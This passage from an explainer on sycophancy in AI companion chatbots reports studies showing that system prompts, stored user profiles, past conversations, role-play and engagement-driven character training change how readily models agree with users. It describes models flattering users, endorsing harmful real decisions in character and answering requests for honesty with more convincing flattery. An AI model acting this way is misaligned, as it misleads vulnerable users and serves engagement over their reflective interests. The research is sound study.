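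An instruction to stick to the facts reduced sycophancy in all eight models. It also made them withhold deserved validation more often, and about half of these new failures were severe. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of the four models tested with it. A developer who uses the system prompt to tell a companion to stick to the facts may therefore get one that questions a bereaved user's grief.

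Personal information about the user also makes models more likely to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. Including an earlier conversation also raised it, even when that conversation came from a different invented user, while a long stretch of impersonal analysis slightly lowered it. Companions routinely store both profiles and past conversations. The woman's chatbot can bring up the hospital stay because it has this stored information, but having it may also make the chatbot less likely to do so.

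Role-play poses a harder problem because the user may want a character who agrees. A model successfully trained to be candid might spoil harmless fiction by staying candid when the user asks for an adoring boyfriend, or it might play the part so fully that it approves of the user's real decision to cut off a sister. Maiya and colleagues tested whether their models would drop a character on request, but not whether a candid model would keep its judgment while playing a flatterer. They also found that training makes a character hard to remove, so a companion trained to flatter may respond to a request for honesty with more convincing flattery.

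### Would companies that sell companionship use it?

A company can use character training for either purpose, and its income may depend on which it chooses. Knox and colleagues note that the designers of Xiaoice explicitly optimized it for engagement. They distinguish between giving people what they want now, such as a cigarette for someone who is trying to quit, and giving them what they want for themselves on reflection. The woman may want agreement tonight and also want to stay close to her sister, and engagement figures measure the first wish much better than the second.

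The companion company also often makes the final decisions about how a model behaves toward users. It may license a model that its developer trained to be candid, then add a devoted persona, a stored profile and instructions to keep the user talking. Or it may take an open model and train the character it wants. Good results for the underlying model would then be weak evidence about the companion people use. Testing whether that companion agrees too readily would require testing it as sold, with its persona and memory switched on and after many evenings of conversation.
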